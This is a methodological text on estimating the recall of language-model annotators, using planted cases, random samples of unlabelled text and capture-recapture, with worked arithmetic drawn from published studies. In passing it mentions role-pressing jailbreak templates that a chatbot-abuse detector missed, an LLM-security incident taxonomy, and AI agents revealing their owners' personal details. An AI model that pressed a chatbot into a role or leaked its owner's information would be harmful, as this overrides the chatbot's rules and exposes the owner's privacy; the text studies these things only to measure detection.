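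Recall is not always low, however. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024), an older study, found that GPT-4's recall exceeded its precision on 20 of 27 annotation tasks from published social science. Median recall was 0.83 and median precision was 0.65, measured on 1,000 human-labelled texts per task. Pangakis and Wolken therefore suggested using the model as a first pass and having people review everything it labels. This works well if recall is high, because reviewers can remove the false positives and few correct labels are missing.

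Researchers cannot easily tell whether a new task is one of those with high recall. The lowest recall among the 27 tasks was 0.25, and nine tasks had a precision or recall below 0.5. Results from similar data were also a poor guide. Two tasks used the same collection of political speeches, but F1 was 0.26 for one and 0.81 for the other.

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and recent comparisons with experts look better. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* reports a 2026 benchmark of humanitarian interview transcripts in which the best models agreed with an expert answer key 87% to 93% of the time. But overall agreement, like accuracy, is a poor measure of recall for a rare code.

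### Asking a model to list everything

Because exhaustive reading is slow, some researchers have used a second model to do it. *Sensory-Aware Sequential Recommendation via Review-Distilled Representations* (Yoon, Park and Koh, 2026) describes a system that extracts sensory descriptions, such as "scent: vanilla", from product reviews to improve shopping recommendations. In a catalogue of beauty products, 98% of the items received at least one description, and 94.8% of the descriptions had support in the passage the system cited. The first figure measures coverage, and the second measures something close to precision.

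To estimate recall, Yoon and colleagues had another language model read a separate sample of items and list every mention of something a person could see, touch, smell, taste or hear. This auditing model made its list without access to the system's categories or output, then sorted the mentions into those categories in a separate step. The order matters because an auditor that started from the system's descriptions might have focused on the same passages as the system.

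The auditor listed 3,070 mentions in 293 items, and the system had captured 49.9% of them (95% interval 47% to 53%). By a looser standard, which requires only that the system recorded the attribute somewhere for the same item, the figure was 90.7%. If three passages mention a cream's vanilla scent and the system extracts one, it misses two mentions but still records the scent. That is probably enough for a recommendation system, but a study of how often customers mention scent would miss about half of the mentions.

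In the audit, the system's limit of twelve recorded descriptions per item also helped to explain the misses. The system missed 53% of mentions in items that reached this limit, compared with 39% in the others.

A model's list is only useful for estimating recall if it is nearly complete or if its omissions are unrelated to the system's. Let d be the share of all real mentions that the auditor lists. If the system finds a share r₁ of the mentions on the list and r₀ of the mentions missing from it, its true recall is

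dr₁ + (1 − d)r₀.

The audit measures only r₁, which equals the true recall if d is 1 or if r₀ equals r₁. The second condition is doubtful because both models can easily overlook the same brief or indirect mentions. If they do, r₀ is lower than r₁ and the audit overstates recall.

Yoon and colleagues found evidence that d was below 1. They had the auditor read some items repeatedly, and the third pass still added 19% new mentions, though they had hoped for less than 10%. They conclude that their figure "likely overestimates true recall". Suppose the full list would have been 19% longer, so that d is 0.84. Recall would then be 45% if the system had found 20% of the extra mentions, and 42% if it had found none. Further passes might have added more mentions.

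An auditor can also invent mentions, which make recall look too low because the system could not have found them. Yoon and colleagues put the auditor's invention rate at 3.4%, which would change the recall estimate by less than two percentage points if the system had matched none of the invented mentions. They had no human labels, so they could not correct for the auditor's mistakes. Having a person read even 20 or 30 items in full would have given them some idea of how many mentions the auditor missed.

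### Planting cases with known answers

Researchers who plant cases know which ones they inserted, so they don't need to find every correct label in a natural text. Planted cases are real examples of what the model should find, so they test the model, whereas the decoys described in the previous section are wrong labels that test the reviewers.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in scientific papers to test software that reviews papers and comments on errors. They did this because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper. They collected 74 papers from eight fields and had one language model write small changes that would introduce an error, such as a flipped sign, a false claim or reversed causality. A second model screened out changes that looked like typing mistakes or did not create a real error. A planted error counted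 as detected if one of the system's comments quoted the altered passage and the model that had written the errors judged that the comment's explanation identified the planted error.

On a subset of 24 papers, the best system found 71.6% of the planted errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 77%. Its recall depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Kind of planted error | Recall of the best system |
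|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 85.2% |
| False claim | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 70.0% |
| Small change to an equation or number | 47.3% |

The overall figure therefore depends partly on the mix of errors the researchers planted. If 70% of the planted errors had been small mathematical changes and the other three kinds had made up 10% each, the same system would have scored 57%. With 10% mathematical changes and 30% of each of the others, it would have scored 76%. Applying any of these figures to real papers assumes that real errors come in the same proportions as the planted ones and that, within each kind, they are just as hard to notice.

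Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the planted errors may be easy for language models to detect, because language models wrote and screened them and the tested systems run on language models too. Recall for mistakes that matter to human experts could be lower.

The planted errors also need to be real errors. When people audited 40 of them, they judged 33 to be valid, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. If the same proportions held for all the planted errors, the best system's recall on the valid ones could be anywhere from 66% to 87%, depending on how many of the invalid or ambiguous ones it had flagged.

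The method does not measure precision. When a system comments on a passage that the researchers did not change, it may have raised a false alarm or found an error that was already there. A system can therefore raise its recall on planted errors by commenting on more passages, and the score will not show how many of the extra comments are wrong. Two of the tested systems limit their output to roughly five to ten important comments per paper. They found no more than about a quarter of the planted errors, but their comments might still be more useful to an author than the other systems' comments.

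Feedback from a public version of the best-scoring software, running on a different model, suggests that false alarms are common. Users voted on 690 comments and disliked 283, of which a language model classified 109 as false positives. These votes can't give the missing precision figure, because users voted on only 2.5% of the comments.

A text annotation project could therefore combine planting with acceptance checks. In the running example, suppose researchers write 100 passages that fit the code, mix them into the corpus, and find that the model labels 80. If the model is equally good at finding the natural cases, the 360 accepted labels are 80% of the natural passages that fit the code, so there are 450 such passages and the model missed 90. Allowing for sampling error in the planted test, the total would be between about 415 and 506.

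That calculation assumes that the planted passages are as hard to label as the natural ones, but people who write examples from a codebook tend to write clear ones. If the model's recall on natural cases were 50%, the total would be 720, well outside the interval. Planting more passages would narrow the interval without correcting this error. Real examples from another corpus might make the test more realistic, provided that nobody used the same model to find them.

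*ABCD-LINK* allows a rare comparison of planted and natural cases because it also includes artificial data. A language model was given a real paper or news article and wrote a matching review or second article, with a record of which sentences it had linked. On the artificial news, the retriever's top-ranked sentence alone captured 73% of the planted links. On real news, the retriever found only 57%, even with two proposals per sentence. With three proposals per sentence, it found 36% of the links in artificial reviews and 18% in real ones.

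The planted links thus seem to have been easier to find, and a researcher who relied on them would have overestimated the retriever's recall. The comparison is rough because the real texts came from other sources and may have had more links per sentence, which would lower recall when the number of proposals is fixed.

The pipeline's F1 on artificial text was not consistently higher or lower than on real text. It was 84% on artificial news and 82% on real news, but 41% on artificial reviews and 55% on real ones. F1 also depends on precision, and the artificial data record only the intended links, so any other good link that the pipeline found counted as an error. The researchers used the artificial data only to choose a method, and it worked for that purpose. The pipeline scored higher than the retriever on both kinds of artificial text, and the exhaustive check of real texts gave the same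 ranking.

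## Estimating missed labels from random samples of unlabelled text

Researchers can estimate how many labels a model missed by reading a random sample of the passages it left unlabelled. The misses found this way occur naturally in the corpus, unlike planted cases.

Reviewers first judge all the proposed labels, as before. People then read a random sample of the passages without a label and mark each one the code applies to. The researchers multiply the share they marked by the total number of unlabelled passages to estimate how many labels were missed.

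In the running example, suppose people read 300 of the 9,600 unlabelled passages and find that the code applies to 6. The false omission rate is then 2%, which gives an estimated 192 missed labels across the 9,600 passages. Adding the 360 accepted labels gives 552 correct labels in the corpus, so recall is 360 / 552, or 65%, even though the false omission rate is only 2%. F1 is 720 / (400 + 552), or 76%, and prevalence is 5.5%.

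Without the scaling step, the recall estimate would again have verification bias. The reviewers found 366 passages in total to which the code applies, and the model had labelled 360 of them, so the unscaled estimate would be 98%.

### Intervals and sample size

An estimate based on six misses is imprecise. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) works out the statistics for algorithms that search electronic health records (EHRs) for patients with a disease. It uses the same procedure as above, with people reading the charts of every patient the algorithm flags and of a random sample of the others.

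Let M be the number of unlabelled passages, m the number sampled, c the number of misses found, and p = c / m. The estimated number of missed labels is Mp, and its standard error is

M √((1 − m/M) × p(1 − p) / (m − 1)).

The factor 1 − m/M reduces the standard error as the sample grows, reaching zero when people have read the whole set. In the example, the standard error is 76.5.

As with acceptance rates, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors can give limits above 100%. Tang and colleagues avoid this by calculating the interval on the logit scale, ln(R / (1 − R)), where R is recall, and converting the limits back. In this design, that is the same as multiplying and dividing the estimated number of missed labels by

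exp(1.96 × standard error / estimate).

Here the factor is exp(1.96 × 76.5 / 192), or 2.18. The number of missed labels is therefore between 88 and 419, and recall is between 46% and 80%. The recall range is wide, but without the sample it was 3.6% to 100%.

A project can use the same formulas to choose a sample size before anyone starts reading. It needs a guess at the share of unlabelled passages that are misses. Tang and colleagues obtain theirs by averaging the algorithm's predicted probabilities for the patients it did not flag. They then calculate the expected interval for several sample sizes and choose the smallest sample that is precise enough. A language model that returns only labels gives no such probabilities, so a text project would need a small pilot sample or a range of guesses. With a guess of 2%, the running example gives these intervals:

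| Unlabelled passages read | Expected misses | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 46% to 80% |
| 600 | 12 | 52% to 76% |
| 1,200 | 24 | 56% to 73% |

Reading four times as many passages halves the width of the interval. To estimate recall to within about 10 percentage points, the project would have to read roughly 860 unlabelled passages, more than twice the number of proposals it reviewed.

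### Errors in reading the sample

The formulas hold only if readers judge every sampled passage correctly. Errors matter more here than in reviewing proposals, because real misses are so rare that a few errors can outnumber them. Of the 300 sampled passages, 294 don't fit the code. If readers wrongly apply it to 1% of those, they add about three false misses to the six real ones. The estimate then rises from 192 missed labels to 288, and estimated recall falls from 65% to 56%. If readers instead overlook two of the six real misses, estimated recall rises to 74%.

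A second reader can check each apparent miss with little effort, since there are only a handful. This removes false misses but doesn't find misses that the first reader overlooked. Finding those would require a second reading of the whole sample. Readers who know that the model left every passage unlabelled may also be inclined to agree with it. Mixing in passages that did receive the label and hiding the model's answers would prevent this.

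The sample also has to stay random. In one simulation, Tang and colleagues made patients with the disease slightly more likely to have their charts read than similar patients without it (odds ratio 1.2). This made the recall estimates too low and the intervals less reliable. A text project would introduce the same error if its readers replaced dull passages with more promising ones.

### How well the method recovers a known recall

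Tang and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of 3,000 patients whose true disease status they knew. They varied the prevalence, the algorithm's accuracy and the number of charts read across 162 scenarios, with 2,000 simulated groups for each. Calculating recall from the checked patients alone overstated it by 12.9 percentage points on average. Scaling up the misses reduced the average error to half a percentage point, and the 95% intervals contained the true recall 96% of the time.

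They also applied the method to the RECUR algorithm, which uses diagnosis codes, treatments and other records to detect whether breast cancer has come back. Four reviewers read the charts of all 3,336 eligible patients at one US health system, so the researchers knew the algorithm's true recall and could check how close a small sample came to it. They drew 500 random samples for each of three time limits, leaving out patients whose follow-up was too short.

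| Recurrence within | Unflagged charts read | True recall | Average estimate | Range of 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 125 | 63.0% | 65.5% | 45% to 87% |
| 4 years | 150 | 64.7% | 65.7% | 49% to 94% |
| 5 years | 175 | 67.9% | 69.4% | 56% to 85% |

The estimates are close to the truth on average, but a real project draws only one sample, and its estimate could be far off. With the three-year limit, the published figures imply that the algorithm missed 40 recurrences among about 2,370 unflagged patients. A sample of 125 charts contained about two of these missed recurrences on average, and finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate a lot. The confidence intervals reflected this uncertainty, since they contained the true recall in at least 97% of the samples.

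The averages are all slightly too high because each additional miss lowers the estimated recall by less than the one before. In the running example, finding three misses instead of six would raise the estimated recall by 14 points, to 79%, while finding nine would lower it by only 10, to 56%. Samples with too few misses therefore raise the average more than samples with too many lower it.

### When to sample by risk score

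Most passages in a simple random sample are obvious negatives, from which researchers learn little. If the model also scores how well each passage fits the code, researchers can group the unlabelled passages by score and read a larger share of the passages in groups where misses are likely. They then scale up the count of misses in each group separately and add the results.

Neyman allocation, the most efficient way to divide the readings, makes the number read in each group proportional to the group's size times √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of the group that are misses. Suppose 600 of the 9,600 unlabelled passages have borderline scores and contain 150 of the 192 missed labels, while the other 9,000 contain 42. The rule assigns about 90 of the 300 readings to the borderline group and 210 to the rest. The expected interval for recall narrows from 46%–80% to about 53%–76%. A simple random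 sample would need around 700 readings to give an interval that narrow.

This example is favourable because a quarter of the borderline passages are misses, compared with one in 214 of the others. The gains in the health-records study were much smaller. Tang and colleagues used a cautious version that starts with a simple random sample and switches to Neyman allocation only if, based on that first sample, the estimated variance under simple random sampling is more than 1.1 times that under Neyman allocation. In the simulations, this version narrowed the intervals by about 4% when the risk score strongly predicted where the misses were, and made almost no difference when the score was uninformative.

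For RECUR, the procedure was slightly more accurate than simple random sampling for the four-year limit and slightly less accurate for the other two limits. Even an ideal allocation based on the true miss rates would have improved accuracy little, since the variance of simple random sampling was only 1.08 to 1.24 times that of the ideal allocation. The first sample of 75 charts also contained too few misses to determine reliably which groups had more of them.

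Sampling by score is therefore worthwhile when the scores clearly separate doubtful passages from obvious ones, but a project still has to read some passages from every group. In the favourable example, reading 210 passages from the large group would find about one miss, which represents 43 missed labels. If the project skipped that group, the estimate would leave those labels out.

### A false omission rate reported as a false negative rate

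In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected all the data needed to estimate recall but reported a different figure under a misleading name. They studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and their human owners can only watch. They mainly investigated whether agents take on their owners' habits, but also looked for posts that reveal personal information about the owner, such as a job, a city or an illness. They used Claude Haiku, a small language model, to check 44,588 posts. It flagged 9,601, of which it marked 6,220 as high confidence and 3,381 as medium.

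The researchers then read 600 of the flagged posts. They confirmed 331 of the 376 high-confidence flags (88.0%) and 132 of the 224 medium-confidence flags (58.9%). They also read a simple random sample of 361 of the 34,987 unflagged posts and found 6 disclosures that the model had missed. They call 6/361, or 1.7%, the false negative rate and conclude that missed disclosures are rare.

But 1.7% is the false omission rate. The false negative rate is the share of real disclosures that the model missed, or 1 minus recall. Calculating it requires applying the 1.7% to all the unflagged posts, which gives about 580 missed disclosures. Multiplying the number of flags at each confidence level by the share confirmed gives about 5,480 correct high-confidence flags and 1,990 correct medium-confidence ones.

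The main analysis kept only the high-confidence flags, to avoid false alarms. This means that the correct medium-confidence flags also count as missed.

| | All flagged posts | High-confidence posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Posts counted as disclosures | 9,601 | 6,220 |
| Of these, correct | 7,470 | 5,480 |
| Disclosures missed | 580 | 2,570 |
| Recall | 93% | 68% |
| False negative rate | 7% | 32% |

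The false negative rate is therefore about four times the reported 1.7% for all flags and about nineteen times that figure for the high-confidence flags, which are the ones the paper uses. Because the sample contained only six misses, the recall for all flags could be between about 86% and 97%. The range for the high-confidence flags is narrower, 63% to 71%, because most of the disclosures they miss had medium-confidence flags, which the researchers dropped. These ranges don't include the smaller uncertainty in the two precision figures.

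Luo and colleagues call their count conservative, and these calculations support that. They report that 14.0% of posts disclose something about the owner, while the estimates above imply about 18%. The classifier's 93% recall and 78% precision are also good for a task this subjective.

The wrong name does not affect the paper's own check for classification errors, which correctly uses the 1.7% as a false omission rate. The researchers simulated 1,000 versions of the data, in which each unflagged post had a 1.7% chance of being changed to a disclosure. In every version, agents that resembled their owners more closely were more likely to reveal personal information. However, the simulation assumes that a missed disclosure is equally likely in every unflagged post. If the model missed more disclosures by some kinds of agent than by others, the real relationship could be stronger or weaker. To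 test this, the researchers would need to compare the miss rates of different kinds of agent, and six misses are far too few for that.

A reader can catch this mistake by checking the denominator. If researchers divided the misses by the number of unlabelled texts they read, the result is a false omission rate, even if they call it something else.

### A high miss rate in a small sample

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) reports a much higher figure for the same term. The study searched 1,498,473 user messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations for insults, threats, attempts to override the chatbot's rules and similar behaviour. It flagged 4.96% of the messages with at least one of two detectors: a list of text patterns, and labels from an OpenAI content filter.

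An author also read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in 4 of them, or 13.8%, with an interval from 5.5% to 30.6%. This is again a false omission rate, although the paper describes it as a first estimate of the detectors' false negative rate. The detectors left about 1.42 million messages unflagged, so a rate of 13.8% would mean 196,000 missed cases. They flagged only about 74,000 messages. If every flag were correct, recall would be 27%, or 49% at the lower end of the interval. Many of the flags were wrong, so actual recall would be lower.

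That calculation assumes a random sample, but the author read the first 29 of 300 unflagged messages, and those 29 all came from the same part of the collection. Three of the four misses were templates for soliciting content or pressing the chatbot into a role. Users of this site often paste the same template many times, so one part of the collection may contain unusually many copies. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the interval is therefore only nominal.

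The check shows that both detectors miss some mistreatment, and the paper's claim that recall is "materially incomplete" is reasonable. But the check can't be used to estimate how much they miss. Reading the other 271 messages would have covered more of the collection and, if the rate had stayed the same, reduced the sampling uncertainty to about ±4 percentage points.

### Many categories at once

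When a model sorts every text into one of several categories, few texts may be left unlabelled. Most of the texts it missed for one category will then be in the other categories, so the sample has to include those texts too.

Lambros and Wilson (2026) faced this problem on a larger scale in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes this Top 10 to rank the security risks of applications built on language models, based largely on practitioners' votes. The study compared the votes with 6,639 reported incidents, which three language models had sorted into 20 risk categories or marked as out of scope.

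The researchers measured precision and recall separately. They checked 323 of the models' classifications to help estimate precision, and one reviewer assigned a category to each of 1,200 incidents to measure recall. Precision ranged from 93% for the best categories to 13% for attacks on the databases that language models search. The study then used both measures to correct the number of incidents in each category. The basic arithmetic is

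correct labels in the corpus = proposed labels × precision / recall.

In the running example, this is 400 × 0.90 / 0.652 ≈ 552, the same as before. Lambros and Wilson used a Bayesian model that carries the uncertainty in precision and recall through to the corrected counts. For many categories, the result was compatible with ten or more positions in the ranking.

About 38% of the 1,200 sampled incidents belonged to none of the 20 categories, which leaves an average of 37 per category. If the models had found 70% of 37 incidents, the interval for recall would run from about 54% to 82%. At the same recall, rarer categories would have wider intervals because they have fewer incidents.

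The study assumed some of its inputs. All 323 precision checks used security advisories, so none covered the 342 incidents from a database of news about harm caused by AI. For those incidents, the study also had no direct measure of recall in 16 of the 20 categories, so it assumed roughly 1%, with wide uncertainty. At a recall of exactly 1%, each correct label would stand for 100 real incidents, so the corrected counts for these categories depend heavily on the assumed recall.

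The 1,200 judgments also show how much a reviewer's answers can change after seeing those of models. The reviewer first chose a category from the text alone, then saw the three models' votes and made a final decision. The first choices disagreed with the models' consensus for 75% of the incidents, and the final ones for 46%. Recall measured against the final labels will therefore be higher than recall measured against the first ones, whether the changes reflect anchoring or the correction of mistakes. The researchers published both sets of labels, so others can calculate the difference.

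### When the sample contains no misses

For a rare code, even a large sample of unlabelled passages may contain none that the model missed. The estimated recall is then 100% and its estimated standard error is zero, but the model may still have missed passages outside the sample.

If a share q of the unlabelled passages are misses (the false omission rate), the chance that m of them drawn at random contain no misses is about (1 − q)ᵐ. It falls to 5% when q is about 3 / m, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A sample of 300 with no misses is therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a false omission rate of up to 1%.

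In the running example, 1% of the unlabelled passages is 96 missed labels, so recall could be as low as 360 / 456, or 79%. Tang and colleagues give an exact version of this bound for samples from a finite set. They use the lower limit of a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%. In the example, their method gives up to 115 missed labels and a recall of at least 76%.

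To show at the 5% level that recall is at least 90%, the project would have to rule out more than 40 missed labels, which takes a random sample of about 720 with no misses. Most models that meet the target would fail this test. If the true recall were 95%, with 19 labels missed, a sample of 720 would have only a 23% chance of containing none of them. A project that finds one or two misses can still estimate recall, but the lower confidence limit will be below 90%.

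The problem is much worse when the confirmed labels are few and the corpus is large. In the chat logs studied by Moore and colleagues, people confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. Recall is at least 90% only if the model missed no more than 7 others. If researchers read a random share f of the unflagged user messages, the chance that their sample includes none of k missed messages is about (1 − f)ᵏ. To rule out 8 misses with 95% confidence, they need (1 − f)⁸ to be at most 0.05, which means reading at least about 31% of the unflagged user messages and finding no misses.

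If users wrote about half of the 391,562 messages in the logs, researchers would have to read about 61,000 messages without finding a miss. Reading them at 20 seconds each would take about 340 hours.

A weaker guarantee, that the model found at least half of the suicidal messages, is more practical. Researchers would have to rule out 70 or more misses, which requires reading about 8,200 of the unflagged user messages (4%), again without finding a suicidal one. If they found one, the estimated recall would be 74%, but the lower limit would drop from 50% to 38%.

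The model's scores could reduce the work. Reading all the messages with middling scores, below the cutoff of 9 out of 10, would probably be the quickest way to find more cases. Suppose this turned up another 40, bringing the total to 109 confirmed messages. Recall would then be at least 90% if no more than 12 others were missing. To rule out 13 or more, researchers would still have to read a random sample of about a fifth of the remaining messages. They couldn't skip the lowest scores, because a message that refers to suicide only through an unfamiliar euphemism might well have received a zero.

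## Estimating recall by comparing several annotators or search systems

Researchers can avoid reading a large random sample of unlabelled text by having several annotators code the same corpus and using the passages each one finds to identify those the others missed. As shown earlier, counting two annotators' accepted labels gives only the ratio of their recalls. Matching those labels passage by passage can also give an estimate of each annotator's recall, but the estimate depends on assumptions that often fail.

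### Merging the confirmed labels

The simplest method is pooling, which merges the accepted labels from all the annotators and treats the merged set as complete. An annotator's share of the merged set is its relative recall. In the running example, reviewers accepted 360 labels from annotator 1 and 630 from annotator 2. If 252 of these labels are shared, the merged set has 360 + 630 − 252 = 738 labels, so relative recall is 49% for annotator 1 and 85% for annotator 2.

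If the reviewers judged correctly, these figures are upper limits on true recall, because any label that both annotators missed is absent from the 738. Relative recall also depends on which other annotators took part. Annotator 1's relative recall would be 100% if no one else had taken part, and it would fall from 49% to 43% if a third annotator added 100 new confirmed labels.

Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, used pooling to evaluate entity linking, the task of finding names in a text and connecting each to its Wikipedia page. They compared two systems of the time with the existing human labels on eight datasets, and collected 167,432 annotations from crowdworkers. The workers saw each highlighted name with its link and could confirm, replace or remove the link, but they could not add a missing name.

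The workers confirmed nearly everything. The counts in the paper's table imply a confirmation rate above 99.8%, although its text gives a rate of around 90% for many datasets. Anchoring may explain part of the high rate, and Ding and colleagues mention that people tend to accept whatever option they are given.

In this study, recall is a source's confirmed labels divided by the merged set of confirmed labels for that dataset. The human labels were scored like any other source, and they did poorly. On the ACE2004 dataset, they lacked nearly 65% of the merged set, so their relative recall was at most about 35%. The study is good evidence that the human answer key was incomplete. It can't show how complete the two systems were, because workers never saw names that both systems and the original annotators had missed.

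In literature reviews, for example, researchers screen titles and abstracts before reading full papers. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared two human screenings and seven language-model runs on 1,131 records. The best run kept 83.9% of the 316 records that proved eligible on full reading. They call this "operational" recall because nobody read the full text of another 272 records. Of these, 209 were not selected in the screenings used to choose papers for full reading, and 63 were unavailable. If a tenth of the 272 were eligible and the best run had kept none of those, its recall would be 77%.

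### Misses that all annotators share

Pooling works best when annotators miss different things, but models given the same instructions and input often miss the same ones. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models check 15,600 annual reports of US companies for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four models used the same prompt and read the same passages, which were selected by fixed rules. Two other language models then read 420 of the reports in full, and Gun resolved their disagreements.

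Among 220 sampled reports that none of the four models had flagged, the full readings found 16 with a qualifying limit. After weighting, and counting 50 more misses that a separate check found, Gun estimates that about one in eight qualifying reports went unflagged by all four models. Even a perfect check of every report flagged by at least one model would therefore miss 12% of the qualifying reports. A model with a relative recall of 80% would have a true recall of about 70%.

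All 16 misses came from rules that the models shared. In five, the relevant clause was outside the selected text. In eight, the prompt did not cover that kind of clause, although Gun's definition did. The other three failed automatic checks on the models' output, including one limit that every model had extracted correctly from a sentence that ran across a page break. A fifth model with the same rules would recover few of these.

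Statistical analysis of the agreement didn't reveal the problem either. Gun fitted a Dawid–Skene model, which infers each annotator's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. It estimated that the annotating models had recall of 87% to 93%, and that a report none of them flagged had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a limit. Based on the full readings, that chance was about 5%. The full readings also found limits in about 31% of reports, while no annotating model flagged more than 25%, so recall could not exceed about 80% even if every flag was right. The full readings may contain mistakes too, since language models did most of the work, but those models were given the text that the selection rules had left out.

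Models can also share errors for reasons other than a common pipeline. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models classified the same items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The paper estimates that the nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges.

Using different models helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that separate runs of one model shared 52% to 62% of the errors they found in a reviewing task, while runs of different models shared 37% to 46%. The difference is only suggestive, because two models can also overlap less when one finds far more errors than the other.

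### Estimating unseen labels from the overlap

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between annotators to estimate how many labels none of them found. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals: they mark the animals in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. In the running example, annotator 1 found 252 of annotator 2's 630 accepted labels, or 40%. If those 630 are typical of all correct labels, annotator 1 found 40% of the total, which must be 360 / 0.40 = 900. In general, with a₁ and a₂ accepted labels and m shared ones,

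estimated total = a₁a₂ / m.

This puts the number of labels that both annotators missed at 900 − 738 = 162. Annotator 1's recall is 40% instead of the 49% from pooling, and annotator 2's is 70% instead of 85%.

A standard version of the formula, due to Chapman, gives a 95% interval of about 852 to 946 for the total, or 38% to 42% for annotator 1's recall. This is far narrower than the previous section's interval from reading 300 unlabelled passages. But it covers only sampling error, and it assumes that one annotator is no more likely to find a label when the other has found it.

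This assumption fails if some passages are easier than others. In the following corpus, the two annotators are independent within each group of passages:

| | Correct labels | Annotator 1 finds | Annotator 2 finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy passages | 600 | 300 (50%) | 480 (80%) | 240 |
| Hard passages | 750 | 60 (8%) | 150 (20%) | 12 |
| All | 1,350 | 360 | 630 | 252 |

The bottom row has the same 360, 630 and 252 as before, so the estimate is still 900, but the true total is 1,350. Annotator 1's recall is 27%, well below the 40% that capture-recapture gives. The easy passages raise the overlap, which makes both annotators look more thorough than they are. Passages that neither annotator could find would add to the true total without changing the estimate.

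The screening study by Figalová and colleagues shows how large this error can be. Two runs of GPT-5.4 with the same settings each kept about 261 of the 316 eligible records, and only 29 eligible records were kept by just one run. The runs therefore shared about 247 eligible records and found about 276 between them. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of 277, which implies that the runs missed one eligible record, when they actually missed at least 40.

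### When the estimate can be trusted

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture by using it to estimate the number of actions by AI agents from incomplete logs when the true total was known. Two of the logs passed through relays that Theodoro shut down at the same time, so both tended to lose the same actions. A different kind of record, the system's final state, showed which changes survived but not those the agent later overwrote.

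Combining the logs with the final state gave a 95% interval that contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting those as failures lowers the result to 269 of 300. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average, out of roughly 316 to 353.

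For text annotation, this suggests pairing a language model with something that misses passages for different reasons, such as a person who reads them without seeing the model's labels. Two models with the same prompt are more like the two logs. Even a dissimilar pair doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. When Theodoro simulated a loss rate one fifth higher for actions that the final state couldn't show, the interval contained the true value only 19% of the time and was barely wider than before. Nothing in the output revealed the problem, so researchers have to judge from their study's design whether the annotators are likely to miss the same passages.

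They can also show how much the answer depends on that judgment. The odds ratio between two annotators is the odds that one finds a label when the other has found it, divided by the odds when the other has missed it. A value of 1 means independence. Multiplying the estimated 162 unseen labels by another odds ratio gives the estimate for that ratio. At an odds ratio of 2, both annotators missed 324 labels and annotator 1's recall is 34%. At 4, both missed 648 and annotator 1's recall is 26%. The table of easy and hard passages has an odds ratio of about 3.8. Reporting recall over this range of odds ratios is more honest than reporting only 38% to 42%.

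Dependence can also inflate the estimated total. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe an earlier project that collected citations in mathematics textbooks once by label and once by name. Textbook authors usually need only one of the two, so the lists overlapped little and the estimate was too high. Telling one model to look for explicit statements and another to look for hints would have the same effect.

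### Wrong labels and small overlaps

A label that reviewers accept by mistake usually lengthens one annotator's list without adding to the overlap, which inflates the estimated total. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this on a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A compiled index recorded 74,660 cases in which one of 1,000 sampled files used a statement from another file. A simple text search proposed 14,704 such cases, of which 12,025 were right, a precision of 82%. Treating the index and the search as two annotators gives an estimated total of 74,660 × 14,704 / 12,025, or about 91,300. This is too high by a factor of exactly 1 divided by the search's precision, or about 1.22.

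The simple search's recall, only 16%, cancels out of that ratio. A more careful search with 87% precision and 45% recall gave an estimate 1.14 times the true number. The simple search's estimate was wrong even though the very large sample gave it a narrow 95% interval, from 90,654 to 91,930, by the usual method.

When both lists contain wrong labels but share none of them, the estimated total is too high by a factor of 1 / (Q₁Q₂), where Q₁ and Q₂ are the shares of each list's accepted labels that are correct. In the earlier case of lenient reviewers, 340 of annotator 1's 360 accepted labels were correct, and 495 of annotator 2's 630 were. If the 252 shared labels are all correct, the corrected estimate is 340 × 495 / 252, or 668, instead of 900. Annotator 1's estimated recall is then 51% instead of 40%. Wrong labels that both annotators produce and reviewers accept both times increase the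 overlap and bring the estimate back down by an unknown amount.

Failing to match two records of the same item also inflates the estimated total, and this can happen when annotators mark spans. If 50 of the 252 shared labels went unmatched, the estimate would rise from 900 to 1,123.

Rare codes have too few labels for the method to be stable. Suppose two annotators have 9 and 12 accepted labels and share 3. The estimated total is then 36. With 2 shared labels it would be 54, and with 4 it would be 27. If they shared none, the formula would divide by zero.

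### Recall in search results

Researchers who review only the passages a search system returns also don't know how many relevant ones it missed. Suppose a system returns ten passages for a query and reviewers find six of them relevant. Precision at 10, the share of the top ten that is relevant, is 60%. Recall at 10, the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top ten, is 100% if the corpus holds only those six relevant passages and 10% if it holds 60.

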